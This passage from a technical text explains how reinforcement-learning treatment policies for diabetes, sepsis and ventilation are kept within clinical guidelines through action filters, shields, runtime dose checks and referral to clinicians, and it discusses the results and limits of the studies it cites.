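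For the four diabetes rules, computing the mask takes a few comparisons per visit. A rule against treatments that are too likely to lead to a dangerous state takes much more computation, because the program has to predict the result of every treatment for every patient. *Confessions of a Masked MDP* (2026) points out that computing the mask can be the slowest part of the calculation, and that designers who can't compute it beforehand usually go back to penalties.

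### Filtering after training or during it

The simplest approach is a *late filter*. Training runs as usual, and the program removes forbidden treatments only when it makes a recommendation. Its weakness is that the Q-values are still calculated as if the forbidden treatments would be available later.

Suppose the rules permit a patient to receive either treatment A or treatment B today. B has a Q-value of 5. A weakens the kidneys, so at the next visit a rule forbids the drug with the highest Q-value, which is 10, and the best permitted drug is worth only 2. If we ignore discounting and any reward before the next visit, ordinary training gives A a Q-value of 10, so the policy recommends A. At the next visit, the filter removes the drug worth 10, and the patient gets the one worth 2.

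The alternative is to apply the filter inside every Bellman update as well, so that the maximum covers only permitted treatments:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a' \in A_F(s')} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \,\right]$$

A now has a Q-value of 2, so the policy recommends B and the patient gets 5. Neither policy breaks a rule, but only the second accounts for the rules when planning ahead.

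*Deep Constrained Q-learning* (2020) illustrates this update with a similar example. Ordinary training learns a path worth 3 that passes through an unsafe state. A late check blocks that path at the last fork, where the only remaining option is worth 1. With the rule inside the update, the program takes a different path from the start, worth 2. *Deep Inverse Q-learning with Constraints* (2020) adds that the update yields the best values achievable under the rules. That result requires accurate learning about every permitted treatment, which hospital records rarely allow.

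Filtering during training also helps in offline learning, where forbidden treatments are usually rare in the records and easily overrated. In the earlier example, one overrated treatment raised the target for the treatment before it from 59.4 to 99. If a rule had forbidden the overrated treatment, a filter applied only after training would have blocked it but left the earlier treatment's score inflated. A filter during training would have kept the target at 59.4.

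Late filters, however, work with any existing policy, including one that only imitates clinicians, and they need no retraining. If a guideline panel changes a threshold, a hospital can update the filter the same day. Even a program trained with a filter still needs one when it makes recommendations, because the forbidden treatments can keep high Q-values.

### The diabetes results

Nambiar and colleagues used a late filter. They trained one program with conservative Q-learning and another with a double deep Q-network, a common form of Q-learning that doesn't penalise rare treatments. Of the 71,863 patients, 60% were for training, 20% for choosing settings and 20% for testing. The researchers repeated the procedure with three random splits. Before filtering, the policies followed the four rules in these shares of the visits where each rule applied:

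| Rule against starting | Clinicians | Conservative Q-learning | Ordinary Q-network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metformin, eGFR below 30 | 99.6% | 99.3% | 90.0% |
| SGLT2 inhibitor, eGFR below 45 | 99.8% | 99.6% | 88.1% |
| GLP-1 drug after pancreatitis | 100.0% | 99.7% | 94.3% |
| Sulphonylurea, age above 70 | 98.1% | 98.7% | 93.1% |

Each rule forbids only one of 13 actions, so a program that chose at random would follow each rule 12 times out of 13, or 92.3% of the time. The ordinary network did about as well as chance.

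The filter raised all these figures to 100%, but it barely changed how closely the policies matched medical practice. Conservative Q-learning recommended the doctor's actual choice in 62.5% of visits before filtering and 62.6% after. For the ordinary network, agreement went from 1.5% to 1.6%. When the filter blocked one of the program's unusual recommendations, the program chose the treatment with the next-highest Q-value, which was typically just as unusual.

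At visits where HbA1c was above the 7% target, the ordinary network recommended raising a dose or adding a drug 97.5% of the time before filtering and 97.1% after, while clinicians did so 40.3% of the time. Nambiar and colleagues suspect that some clinicians were too slow to intensify treatment, so disagreeing with them isn't always a mistake. But a policy that intensifies treatment at nearly every such visit can overtreat many patients without breaking any of the four rules.

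Estimates from the records also favoured conservative Q-learning. Its filtered policy scored 3.7 on the program's reward scale, compared with −0.2 for the filtered ordinary network and −6.7 for the clinicians. The last two figures varied by more than 3 points between splits. The estimate for the ordinary network is especially unreliable because its recommendations rarely matched the treatments patients received.

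Nambiar and colleagues also tried to make conservative Q-learning less cautious. "Maintain", "increase" and "decrease" dominate the records, and the most common action accounts for 64% of visits, so the researchers repeated examples of rare treatments in the training data and removed some examples of common ones. The resulting policy agreed with doctors in only 41.3% of visits and followed the sulphonylurea rule in 93.1%. Its estimated value fell from 5.7 to 4.7 after filtering, while the value of a version trained only with the removal step rose from 5.1 to 5.8. Both changes are too small relative to the variation between splits to show whether filtering helped or hurt. The lower compliance does show that the filter has to correct a policy more often when the policy departs further from practice.

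### A bound on the cost of filtering

Nambiar and colleagues also prove a limit on how much a late filter can cost. Let G be the gap in expected reward between the unfiltered policy and the best possible policy without rules, and let G_c be the gap between the filtered policy and the best policy that obeys the rules. A slightly tightened version of their result, which follows from the same proof, is

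$$G_c \le G + \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{1-\gamma}\; p$$

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest rewards possible at one visit, and p is the probability that the unfiltered policy breaks a rule at least once during a patient's treatment. The reasoning has two steps. If the policy never breaks a rule, the filter changes nothing and costs nothing. If it does, the loss can't exceed the difference between the best and worst possible courses of treatment.

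The second step makes the bound very loose. Rewards in the diabetes program range from −6 to 1, a difference of 7, so with a discount factor of 0.99 the fraction equals 700. If the policy breaks a rule in 1% of patients, the bound allows a loss of 7 points, nearly twice the estimated value of the conservative policy. The value of p can also be much higher than the violation rate at a single visit, because the patients in these records averaged 18 visits each.

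The bound therefore supports only the conclusion that a late filter sacrifices little performance when the policy seldom needs it. We can infer little from it about a policy like the ordinary network's. The bound also depends on G, which nobody can measure from records alone.

### The ventilation study

den Hengst and colleagues compared the two kinds of filter directly. The full details of an earlier version appear in the thesis of den Hengst (2023), in *Learning to Behave*. The starting point was VentAI, a program for setting ventilators that Peine, Hallawa and colleagues (2021), in *Development and validation of a reinforcement learning algorithm*, had built without these guideline rules. den Hengst and colleagues used the records of 10,581 periods of ventilation from the AI Clinician's Boston hospital, divided into four-hour windows and sorted into 650 states.

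At each decision the program chooses three settings. Tidal volume is the amount of air in each breath, measured in millilitres per kilogram of ideal body weight. PEEP (positive end-expiratory pressure) is the pressure left in the lungs after the patient breathes out. The third setting is the share of oxygen in the inhaled air. Each setting is divided into seven bands, so there are 7 × 7 × 7 = 343 possible actions.

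The rules come from a strategy for protecting injured lungs. In the trial that introduced it, patients who received small breaths died less often and spent more days off the ventilator than patients who received larger ones. The strategy starts at 6 mL/kg, but the clinicians who helped with the encoding relaxed the limit to 8.5 because they regarded the guideline as advice and not as a strict order. The other rules tie PEEP to oxygen:

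| Oxygen in the inhaled air | Permitted PEEP (cmH₂O) |
|---|---|
| 30% to under 50% | 5 |
| 40% to under 60% | 4–8 |
| 50% to under 70% | 8–10 |
| 70% to under 80% | 10–14 |
| 80% to under 90% | 14 |
| 90% to under 100% | 14–18 |
| 100% | 18–24 |

These rules don't mention the patient's condition, so the filter permits the same 72 of the 343 actions for everyone.

The late filter in this study works on probabilities. It sets the probability of every forbidden action to zero and scales up the rest until they add up to 1:

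$$\pi_C(a\mid s) = \frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\sum_{a' \in A_F(s)} \pi(a'\mid s)}$$

If a policy would choose a forbidden action 60% of the time and two permitted ones 30% and 10% of the time, the filtered policy chooses the permitted ones 75% and 25% of the time. But if a policy gives all its probability to forbidden actions, the permitted actions' probabilities sum to zero and can't be rescaled. The program then used the clinicians' usual choices without checking them against the rules. Because of this fallback, the late filter made the policies more compliant than the clinicians, but not fully compliant. The late filter of Nambiar and colleagues avoids this problem by taking the permitted action with the highest Q-value.

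The filter inside training gave full compliance and a higher estimated return than the late filter. Den Hengst confirmed the difference in return with a significance test across 20 random splits of the data, and it agrees with the example of treatments A and B. Both filtered policies had higher estimated survival than the clinicians' policy, and the policy without rules had slightly higher estimated survival than either filtered policy.

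All these survival estimates come from one method, which scores each policy by fitting a new set of Q-values to the records. A second method, which reweights real patients by how closely their treatment matched the policy, was barely usable for policies that always choose the highest Q-value, because their effective sample size (a measure of how many patients' records support an estimate) was close to zero. A third method, which combines the other two, scored these policies above the clinicians in all 20 splits, but with no matching patients it only reproduced the first method's estimates.

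den Hengst also tested policies that choose at random among actions and favour those with higher Q-values. These overlap more with real treatment. The reweighting method found no significant difference from the clinicians in the direction of worse survival, while the combined method rated these policies significantly worse, with or without a filter. It also rated a plain imitation of the clinicians as significantly worse than the clinicians themselves, so it may be biased against policies of this kind. The study supports the claim that a filter can enforce these rules at little estimated cost. Its evidence that patients would live longer is weak.

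### What "fully compliant" meant in practice

The filter in den Hengst's thesis allowed tidal volumes above the guideline's limit of 8.5 mL/kg. It permitted or blocked settings in bands, and it permitted the whole band from 7.5 to 10 mL/kg, which contains the limit. The thesis's counts of recommended settings show that the fully compliant policy chose this band for 39% of the 28,261 test decisions, any of which could have led to a volume above the limit.

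For the sickest patients, the filter was too strict. The highest oxygen band covered 55% to 100%, so the program couldn't tell the lower rows of the table apart. Judging by the counts, the filter permitted this band only with a PEEP of 7 to 11. Under the encoded guideline, a patient on 90% oxygen should have a PEEP of 14 to 18, but the program couldn't choose one. Clinicians had combined this oxygen band with a PEEP of 11 or more in 359 of the test decisions.

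The rules also had no lower limit on tidal volume. The compliant policy recommended less than 2.5 mL/kg in 512 decisions, while clinicians had done so in 2. In breaths this small, most of the air never gets past the airways to the parts of the lung that absorb oxygen. The unfiltered policy made 502 of these recommendations, so the filter neither caused nor prevented them.

### No benefit from extra rewards

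den Hengst and colleagues also tested whether rewarding good patient conditions improved the policy. They encoded four targets: a plateau pressure (the pressure in the lungs when the flow of air pauses) of at most 30 cmH₂O, a blood pH between 7.2 and 7.5, at most 35 breaths per minute, and an oxygen saturation of at least 88%. If Φ(s) is the share of these targets that the patient meets, multiplied by a weight c, the new reward is

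$$r^{+}(s,a,s') = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Meeting another target adds points, and losing one subtracts them. This is called *potential-based reward shaping*. Over a whole course of treatment, these points cancel apart from the starting value, so in theory they can speed up learning without changing which policy is best.

The researchers tried weights from 0.5 to 6 and found no benefit. The extra reward generally lowered the estimated return, and at a weight of 6 it did so sharply. Den Hengst attributes the sharp drop to the extra points, which at that weight could outweigh the 100 points for survival. There was also little room for improvement, because patients in the records already met 97.8% of the targets on average. Since this form of reward leaves the best policy unchanged, the experiment can't show whether a policy optimised partly for meeting these targets would treat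 patients better.

### What a filter guarantees

A filter guarantees that no recommendation breaks a rule as the program encodes it, however wrong the Q-values are. That is a stronger promise than any penalty or cost limit can make, and it doesn't depend on how much data the program has seen. It does depend on several conditions:

- The encoded rule has to match the guideline, and the measurements have to be correct and recent.
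- Every state needs at least one permitted treatment. *Efficient Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Acceptance-Rejection Method and Augmented MDPs* (2025) includes this in the definition of the problem, but clinical rules don't always satisfy it.
- For the filter inside training, den Hengst adds that the records must contain at least one permitted treatment in every state. Otherwise the program has no evidence for ranking what is left.
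- Each action has to fall entirely on one side of the rule, which the band from 7.5 to 10 mL/kg did not.

Narrower bands would help with the last condition, but they quickly increase the number of combinations. Six ventilator settings with seven bands each give 7⁶ (117,649) actions, most of which would have no patients in the records. Yousuf and colleagues avoid this problem with a method that handles continuous and discrete settings together. Because the method gives an exact number for each continuous setting, a filter can enforce a precise limit, for example by lowering a recommended 9.2 mL/kg to 8.5.

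The guarantee covers the treatment, not the patient's response to it or the quality of the choice among permitted treatments. In *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine*, Roggeveen, Hassouni and colleagues (2024) used 1,118 admissions to train 69,120 models to set PEEP and oxygen for patients with COVID-19, and applied restrictions to block potentially hazardous settings. Of the 138,240 policies they evaluated, 17,182 performed well, but 44% of these no longer did when they changed the balance of rewards used for scoring.

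A filter can also make training harder. In an example from outside medicine, den Hengst's thesis compares programs that planned the hiring and dismissal of staff under limits on dismissals. For one goal, an unconstrained program scored 0.98 but broke the limits in 22% of decisions, while a filtered program broke none and scored 0.75. A third program, which could only hire, also broke none and scored 0.94. The filter presumably left the hiring options open, so the filtered program could have matched this score, but training didn't find the better plan. A drop in performance after filtering may therefore come from the training rather than the rules.

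### Filters that report what they changed

*Enhancing predictive modeling for respiratory support with LLM-driven guideline adherence* (2025) describes a system that lets clinicians know when a filter has overruled the program's first choice. A statistical model first estimates how a patient would do with each form of breathing support and proposes one. A language model turns the guideline into structured rules and checks the proposal against them. If the proposal violates a contraindication, the system replaces it with a permitted alternative, choosing the one with the lowest estimated risk if there are several. If the evidence is weak or data are missing, it uses the guideline's default or asks a clinician.

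Each recommendation carries a label, "unchanged", "corrected" or "deferred", with the guideline passage that led to it. A "corrected" label shows the clinician that the model's estimates conflict with the guideline for this patient. A hospital could also count the corrections, since a model that often needs them has probably learned something wrong. However, the guarantee now depends on the language model interpreting the guideline correctly. If it misses a contraindication, the recommendation would still get the reassuring label "unchanged".

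### Offering several acceptable treatments

After a filter removes the forbidden treatments, the usual policy recommends only one of those that remain, even if several are almost equally good. Tang, Modi and colleagues (2020), in *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, argue that near-equivalent treatments are common in medicine and train policies that return a set of them. The clinician then chooses from the set and can consider information the program lacks, such as the patient's wishes.

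A simple way to define the set is to keep every permitted treatment whose Q-value is within a margin ε of the best:

$$A_\varepsilon(s) = \Big\{ a \in A_F(s) : Q(s,a) \ge \max_{a' \in A_F(s)} Q(s,a') - \varepsilon \Big\}$$

On the AI Clinician's scale, a margin of 4 points corresponds to 2 percentage points of survival. If the permitted treatments have Q-values of 84, 83, 79 and 60, the clinician sees the first two, because they are within 4 points of the highest. The program has to remove forbidden treatments before it applies the margin. Otherwise, if a forbidden treatment had a Q-value of 100, the cutoff would be 96 and none of the permitted treatments would qualify.

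Small differences can add up over a long treatment. If a clinician chose the worst treatment in the set at each of 20 decisions, the total loss could reach 20 × 4 = 80 points, or 40 percentage points of survival. This case is extreme, but it shows that designers can't judge the margin one decision at a time. Tang and colleagues address this by learning the sets during training, so that the Q-values account for later choices from a set.

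A fixed margin also treats all Q-values as equally certain. In a 2022 paper, Marrero instead defines the set by statistical significance, so it contains the treatments that the data can't clearly distinguish from the best one. For the patient recovering from heart surgery, this would probably have kept usual care on the list, but it would also have kept the treatment with only six recorded cases. Treatments with less data are harder to rule out, so this kind of set works best with a minimum number of recorded cases per treatment.

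Offering a set of treatments can also save designers from combining several outcomes into one reward. *Set-valued dynamic treatment regimes* (2012) compares treatments on competing outcomes separately, and illustrates the method with data from studies of depression and schizophrenia. If one drug relieves symptoms better and another has milder side effects, the clinician and patient can see both and decide which matters more to them. With a single reward, the designers would have made that decision for every patient in advance.

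*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025) reports that people made better series of decisions when a program limited their options. It distinguishes these limited sets, which are meant to raise the reward a person achieves, from ordinary masks, which are meant to raise an algorithm's reward. The best list of treatments for a clinician may therefore differ from the best list for a program. A treatment that the program would never choose can safely stay on the program's list, but a clinician might choose it by mistake.

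## Checking each dose before it is given

A runtime check, like a late filter, works with a policy that the hospital can't retrain. But the check is a separate program that needs the policy's final recommendation and not its Q-values, so engineers can test it on its own. It can also use newer measurements than the policy. A policy that works in four-hour windows may base a vasopressor dose on the average blood pressure over that time, while the check can use the pressure at the moment of delivery.

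Once the policy has proposed a dose, the check works out the consequence. For a contraindication, it only has to look up whether the patient's measurements fall under the rule. For a delayed danger, such as low blood sugar two hours after an injection, it has to predict how the patient will respond. It can then do one of four things:

- Pass the dose on unchanged.
- Reduce it to an amount that the rules permit.
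- Replace it with a different treatment.
- Refer the decision to a clinician.

### Blocking a dose before a violation is unavoidable

A check that looks only at the next step can act too late, because a dose that is harmless in itself can lead to a state where every option breaks a rule. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) developed a check called a *shield*, which blocks any action after which a violation could become impossible to prevent.

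One of their examples is a water tank that must stay below 100 litres. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and up to 1 litre per second flows out. Once opened, the valve must stay open for at least three seconds. Opening it at 94 litres could therefore add 6 litres before the controller may close it, bringing the tank to 100, so the shield blocks opening above 93 litres.

To find such points in advance, the shield needs a model that lists every state that could follow each action. Let Next(s, a) be the states that could follow action a in state s. The calculation starts with W as the set of all states that break no rule, and then repeatedly shrinks it:

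$$W \leftarrow \{\, s \in W : \text{some action } a \text{ has } \mathrm{Next}(s,a) \subseteq W \,\}$$

Each round removes the states in which every action could lead outside W. When a round removes no states, W contains exactly the states from which the controller can stay safe indefinitely. The shield then allows an action only if all the states that could follow it are in W.

This reasoning would have prevented the situation in the earlier example, where a patient on the highest of five vasopressor bands developed a dangerous heart rhythm and the rules left no permitted dose. From band 4, the patient could still have moved to band 3. If the model allows for the rhythm disturbance at any time, the shield blocks every increase to band 5. This also keeps band 5 from patients whose blood pressure no lower dose can maintain.

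Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a shield always leaves at least one action available, and that it prevents every safety violation as long as the real environment does only what the model allows for. The model can be coarse and doesn't need exact probabilities, but it must include everything that can happen. This is feasible for a water tank, but a patient's blood sugar can fall because of a skipped meal, a long run or an alcoholic drink, and a shield that allowed for the worst combination might block nearly all insulin.

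Medical researchers therefore tend to work with probabilities. Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas (2024), in *ICU-Sepsis*, turned the records of about 17,000 patients into a simulator with 716 states and the AI Clinician's 25 kinds of action. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) describes a tool that calculates exactly how likely a policy is to reach a given state in this simulator, such as death. To save computation, the tool builds only the states that the policy can reach. Its results are exact only for the simulator, whose probabilities are estimated from hospital records.

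A shield can act before the policy chooses, by giving it a list of safe actions much as a filter would, or after, by correcting the choice if it is unsafe. For the second approach, Alshiekh and colleagues suggest that the policy rank several actions. The shield then carries out the highest-ranked safe action, and picks a different one only if all the ranked actions are unsafe.

### An insulin dose, step by step

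Injected insulin keeps working for hours, so a second dose adds to whatever remains of the first. Clinicians call this stacking. To prevent it, a check needs to know the *insulin on board* (IOB), the amount still active from earlier doses. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, calculate it as

$$\text{IOB}(t) = \sum_{k} b_k\, K(t-k)$$

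where b_k is the dose given at time k and K is the share of it that remains active after the time since then.

Suppose a patient's blood sugar is 250 mg/dL, each unit of insulin lowers it by 30, and the patient injected 3 units 80 minutes ago. For simplicity, let the active share fall in a straight line to zero over four hours. Two thirds of the earlier dose, or 2 units, is then still active. The policy proposes 6 more units, and the check proceeds as follows:

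1. It applies the maximum single dose, here 5 units, and lowers the proposal from 6 to 5.
2. It predicts the lowest blood sugar, which is 250 − 30 × (2 + 5) = 40 mg/dL. Anything below 54 is severe. If the check had ignored the insulin on board, it would have predicted 100 and passed the dose.
3. It finds the doses that keep the prediction at 80 or above. Low blood sugar begins below 70, so this leaves a margin of 10 for errors. Solving 250 − 30 × (2 + d) ≥ 80 gives a dose d of at most 3.67 units.
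4. It selects the nearest permitted dose. A pump that works in steps of 0.1 units has to round down, so the patient gets 3.6 units.

Choosing the nearest permitted dose is called *projection*. If d_π is the dose the policy proposes and D(s) is the set of doses permitted in state s, the delivered dose is

$$d^{*} = \arg\min_{d \in D(s)} |d - d_\pi|$$

For one drug with an upper limit, projection lowers any dose above the limit to the limit itself. With two drugs, the nearest permitted combination depends on how the designers compare changes in each drug, such as whether 100 mL of fluid is a larger change than 0.1 micrograms per kg per minute of a vasopressor. The nearest permitted dose may also not be the best one. A policy that outputs a ranking of doses avoids this problem.

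The example also leaves out food. If a recent meal will raise blood sugar by another 60 mg/dL in the same period, the forecast permits 5.67 units, so the 5-unit maximum sets the limit. A check without the meal in its forecast would allow too little insulin. At a blood sugar of 75, even a dose of zero fails the limit of 80 unless food is expected to raise it. The check then needs a response other than lowering the dose, such as recommending sugar.

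### Tests on virtual diabetes patients

Kwon and colleagues built such a check and tested it on simulated children, adolescents and adults with type 1 diabetes, type 2 with an insulin pump, or type 2 without one. For each of the nine combinations of age group and diabetes type, they trained policies with eight constrained algorithms on a single virtual patient, one simulated day at a time. They then tested each policy for a week on nine other patients. Their main measure was *time in range*, the share of time that blood sugar stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL.

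For seven of the eight algorithms, time in range was 8 to 13 percentage points lower on new patients than on training patients. PPO-Lag, which uses Lagrangian training, dropped from 85.3% to 75.2%. The eighth, PCPO, stayed below 40% on both groups. These drops happened even though the simulator rejected insulin when blood sugar was below 70, within an hour of the last dose, or after eight doses in a day. Fixed limits like these don't adjust to how strongly a particular patient responds to insulin.

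The check takes the doses that the policy prefers, pairs each with every available meal size, and uses a neural network to predict the patient's blood sugar. The network adapts to the patient's recent readings. Combinations that would take blood sugar below 80 or above an upper limit receive a penalty. The table shows time in range with the check, and the gain in percentage points over the same policy without it:

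| Virtual patients | PPO-Lag | CPO, another constrained algorithm | Average gain over all eight algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 85.6% (+8.1) | 85.5% (+4.7) | +4.5 |
| Type 2 with pump | 93.0% (+14.2) | 95.1% (+13.5) | +7.8 |
| Type 2 without pump | 81.8% (+4.5) | 80.0% (+5.2) | +4.4 |

The check could not fix a bad policy, because it only adjusts the options that the policy already favours. PCPO remained at about 35% for type 1 diabetes. In patients without a pump, three algorithms increased time in range but also widened swings in blood sugar.

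Kwon and colleagues compared this with a simpler check that makes no predictions. It blocks insulin and makes the patient eat when blood sugar is below 70, and it blocks insulin below 100 if blood sugar is falling. It forces a correction dose above 250 if less than 2 units of insulin are still active. These rules resemble the safety features of commercial pumps, but they often made control worse than having no check. A large correction dose pushed blood sugar too low, the check made the patient eat, and blood sugar rose again.

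### How far to trust the prediction

The margin of 10 mg/dL comes with a mathematical guarantee. If the chance that the network overestimates blood sugar by more than 10 mg/dL at any point in the forecast is at most α, then any dose with a predicted minimum of at least 80 mg/dL keeps true blood sugar at 70 mg/dL or above with probability at least 1 − α.

Kwon and colleagues justify the margin as roughly twice the network's typical error of 4.4 mg/dL. But when they tested the network on unseen data, the average error was 12.8 mg/dL for adults with type 1 diabetes and 30.0 for children with type 1, and it exceeded 10 in five of the nine patient groups. Some of these errors will be underestimates, which are harmless for this purpose, but a margin of 10 can't make the guarantee very strong for such patients.

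Two design choices weaken the protection further. The researchers switched the predictions off between 60 and 80 mg/dL because small amounts of noise set off repeated, unnecessary corrections, so the policy has no forecast when blood sugar is already low or nearly so. The "shield" is also a soft constraint, which makes unsafe doses less likely but still possible. It subtracts 5, 10 or 15 from the logarithm of their probability and then rescales. If the policy would otherwise choose an unsafe dose 95% of the time, a penalty of 5 still leaves an 11% chance, while a penalty of 10 leaves about 0.1%.

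The virtual patients also followed every recommendation. Kwon and colleagues warn that unannounced meals or acute stress could make the predictions wrong, and that real use would require trials in patients.

### Checking sepsis doses against the guideline

Zhang and Mi (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, combined constrained training with a runtime check. They first trained a policy with a Lagrangian, using four rules based on the 2021 sepsis guideline. The check tested each of the policy's recommendations against the guideline and changed the recommendation where necessary. They ran the experiment on ICU-Sepsis with five random seeds.

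After training alone, the policy had a violation rate of 22.88%, the lowest of all the methods Zhang and Mi compared. Adding the check lowered the rate to 0.41%, a relative reduction of 98.2% (Zhang and Mi give 97.2%). The check changed about 21% of the policy's decisions.

More than one recommendation in five (22.88%) still broke a rule after training meant to prevent this. Other researchers have got lower rates from training alone. *Learning Dynamic Representations and Policies from Multimodal Clinical Time-Series with Informative Missingness* (2026) reports that policies trained with a Lagrangian broke sepsis rules in 5.3% to 7.8% of decisions, compared with 7.9% for clinicians. The rules and setup differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that the 22.88% rate partly reflects the particular rules and simulator used.

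The violation rate fell by about 22.5 percentage points, although the check changed only about 21% of decisions. Zhang and Mi may have counted a decision that broke two rules as two violations. The corrected doses may also have led to states in which the policy broke fewer rules.

It is unclear how the corrections would affect patients. The trained policy had a survival rate of 78.4% in the simulator. Choudhary and colleagues report 78% for clinicians, 78% for a policy that picks treatments at random, and 88% for the best possible policy. Random treatment does so well because the simulator replaces rare treatments, those that clinicians gave 20 times or fewer in a state, with a random choice among the more common ones. When a check swaps one rare dose for another, the simulated patient's chance of survival therefore doesn't change. Choudhary and colleagues warn against using the simulator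 to draw conclusions about medical practice.

ICU-Sepsis also provides only average measurements for each state, so a dose can pass the check and still break the rule for some patients in that state.

### Why some violations remain

A check that compares every dose with fixed rules should be able to reach a violation rate of zero. Any of several problems could have caused the remaining 0.41%.

The check may find no permitted dose, in which case it needs a fallback. In *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (2026), a study of vehicle control, the fallback was emergency braking, which could itself violate the safety limit. A rule may also concern the patient's condition, which no dose can guarantee. In other systems, the check is a learned model and makes mistakes. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) compares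 two checks on the same simulated tasks. One met the strict mathematical conditions for a valid check and had no violations in five runs. The other relied on a neural network's estimates and allowed some violations, though fewer than the methods without a check.

Some checks are designed to allow some errors. The one in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) becomes stricter after its predictions turn out wrong, and limits the long-run share of violations to a level the designers choose. Because the early tasks effectively calibrate the check for later ones, the first patients in a hospital would face a higher risk than later patients.

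An empty set of permitted doses seems the most likely explanation for the violations that remain after Zhang and Mi's check, because the rules are explicit and the program only has to compare 25 treatments. A small difference between the rules in the check and those used to count violations could also cause them. Researchers can tell these causes apart by logging each remaining violation with the options that were available.

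### When the check changes many doses

When 21% of decisions are corrected, corrections are a regular part of treatment. Patients in ICU-Sepsis average about nine decisions each. If every decision had the same independent chance of a correction, 88% of patients would receive at least one changed dose. In practice the corrections probably cluster, so some patients would get a treatment very different from the one the policy recommended.

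A Q-value assumes that the policy also chooses all later treatments, so it can be wrong when a check changes a later dose. Suppose a policy pairs a small amount of fluid now with a high vasopressor dose in the next window. If the check blocks the vasopressor, the patient gets too little of both. Each dose given obeys the rules, but neither the policy nor the check would have chosen the combination. An estimate of survival under the policy alone therefore doesn't apply once a check is in place, and researchers need to evaluate the two together.

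In robotics, *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025) reports that a common type of safety filter often pushed a robot into situations that its policy had not learned to handle and struggled to recover from. A filter that only slowed the robot down along its planned path had a 37% higher success rate. This suggests that reducing a planned dose may disrupt treatment less than switching to another drug. But delays that are usually harmless for a robot are dangerous for a patient in septic shock.

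If the policy keeps learning from new patients, the program must record the dose each patient actually received. In the insulin example, the policy proposed 6 units and the patient got 3.6. If the record shows 6 units and the patient does well, the next update raises the Q-value of a dose that would have caused severe low blood sugar.

Alshiekh and colleagues describe two ways to treat the rejected proposal. The program can penalise it, which trains the policy to avoid that dose but doesn't guarantee that it will. Or the program can credit the proposal with the reward that followed the corrected dose. The policy may then keep proposing 6 units, which is harmless only while the check reduces the dose to 3.6. In both cases the check has to stay on after training. A hospital that switches it off for maintenance, or moves the policy to a pump without it, could deliver doses that no patient received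 during training.

### Asking an expert when the policy is uncertain

A dose can pass every rule and still rest on very little evidence. Some systems therefore refer a decision to an expert when the policy's own estimates are uncertain. Qin, Yu and Wang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Enhanced Online Adaptive Clinical Decision Support*, use five neural networks that each estimate the Q-values. The system measures their disagreement by the standard deviation σ divided by the mean μ, and compresses the result to a number between 0 and 1. In its simplest form, this is

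$$u = \tanh\!\left(\frac{\sigma}{|\mu|}\right)$$

If the five networks give a treatment Q-values of 58, 59, 60, 61 and 62, u is about 0.02. If they give 20, 40, 75, 75 and 90, the mean is still 60, but u is about 0.41. With a threshold of 0.2, the system would request expert review only in the second case. A separate set of rules enforces contraindications and safe ranges for vital signs, so a forbidden treatment is blocked even when the networks' Q-values are close.

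The measure depends on the reward scale. On the AI Clinician's scale, a Q-value near 0 corresponds to a 50% chance of survival. For patients with these odds, dividing the standard deviation by a mean near 0 makes even a small disagreement look very large, so the system would flag them almost every time. Using the standard deviation alone would avoid this.

Agreement between the networks also doesn't show that they are right. In the replica of the AI Clinician, all six recorded patients who received the rare combination of fluid and vasopressor survived. Five networks trained on those records could all overrate the treatment, and because they agreed, the system would not ask for help. Confounding can also go unnoticed, because it biases every network in the same direction. Requiring a minimum number of recorded cases would flag the rare treatment, but it wouldn't detect confounding.

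Experts also take time to answer, and the patient may need treatment in the meantime. Rim (2026), in *SAFE_DTx*, proposes a solution for digital therapeutics, treatments delivered by software, such as an app for depression. One part of the program predicts how the patient will respond to each option and estimates its confidence in each prediction. A second part removes the options that break a rule and picks the best of the rest. If confidence is too low, the program uses the lowest-risk option from a clinically validated protocol and alerts a clinician. If the patient reports suicidal thoughts, the program can be set to do nothing except call for help.

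Rim tested the design on 100 simulated patients with depression over 56 days. The design never crossed a safety limit in 50 runs, while a policy without safety rules caused adverse events in more than half of its runs. That policy also ignored the patient's current state, which made it a weak comparison. Rim presents the results only as an illustration of the design.

The threshold for referring a dose to staff also determines their workload. An intensive care unit with 20 patients and a decision every four hours for each makes 120 decisions a day. If the system referred 21% of them, the share that Zhang and Mi's check changed, staff would have to answer about 25 questions a day, including at night. A cap on referrals would keep the workload manageable, but on a busy day some uncertain doses would go ahead without review.

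## How a treatment can pass every rule and still harm

A runtime check can bring the violation rate close to zero, but this rate measures only what the rules cover. With its filter on, the ordinary diabetes network of Nambiar and colleagues made recommendations that followed all four rules at every visit but matched doctors' choices only 1.6% of the time. A treatment can follow the rules and still cause harm if a rule is incomplete, out of date or unsuited to the patient, or if the program applies a good rule to bad data.

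### Gaps in a rule

The metformin rule forbids only starting the drug, so the program can still recommend maintaining or increasing the dose for a patient who already takes it and whose eGFR has fallen to 25. The compliance figures can't show this problem, because Nambiar and colleagues count any recommendation other than starting metformin as compliant for a patient with an eGFR below 30. A policy that raised the metformin dose of every such patient would score 100%. The gap is likely to matter often, because a policy trained to stay close to the records will frequently recommend "maintain", the most common action in them.

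Removing "maintain" and "increase" for these patients would be only a partial fix. "Decrease" leaves them on metformin too, and so does starting another drug, because the program adds it to the existing prescription. It is safer to write the rule about what the patient would be taking afterwards. If D(s, a) is the set of drugs the patient takes after action a, and F(s) is the set of drugs a patient in state s must not take, the feasible set is

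$$A_F(s) = \{\, a : D(s,a) \cap F(s) = \varnothing \,\}$$

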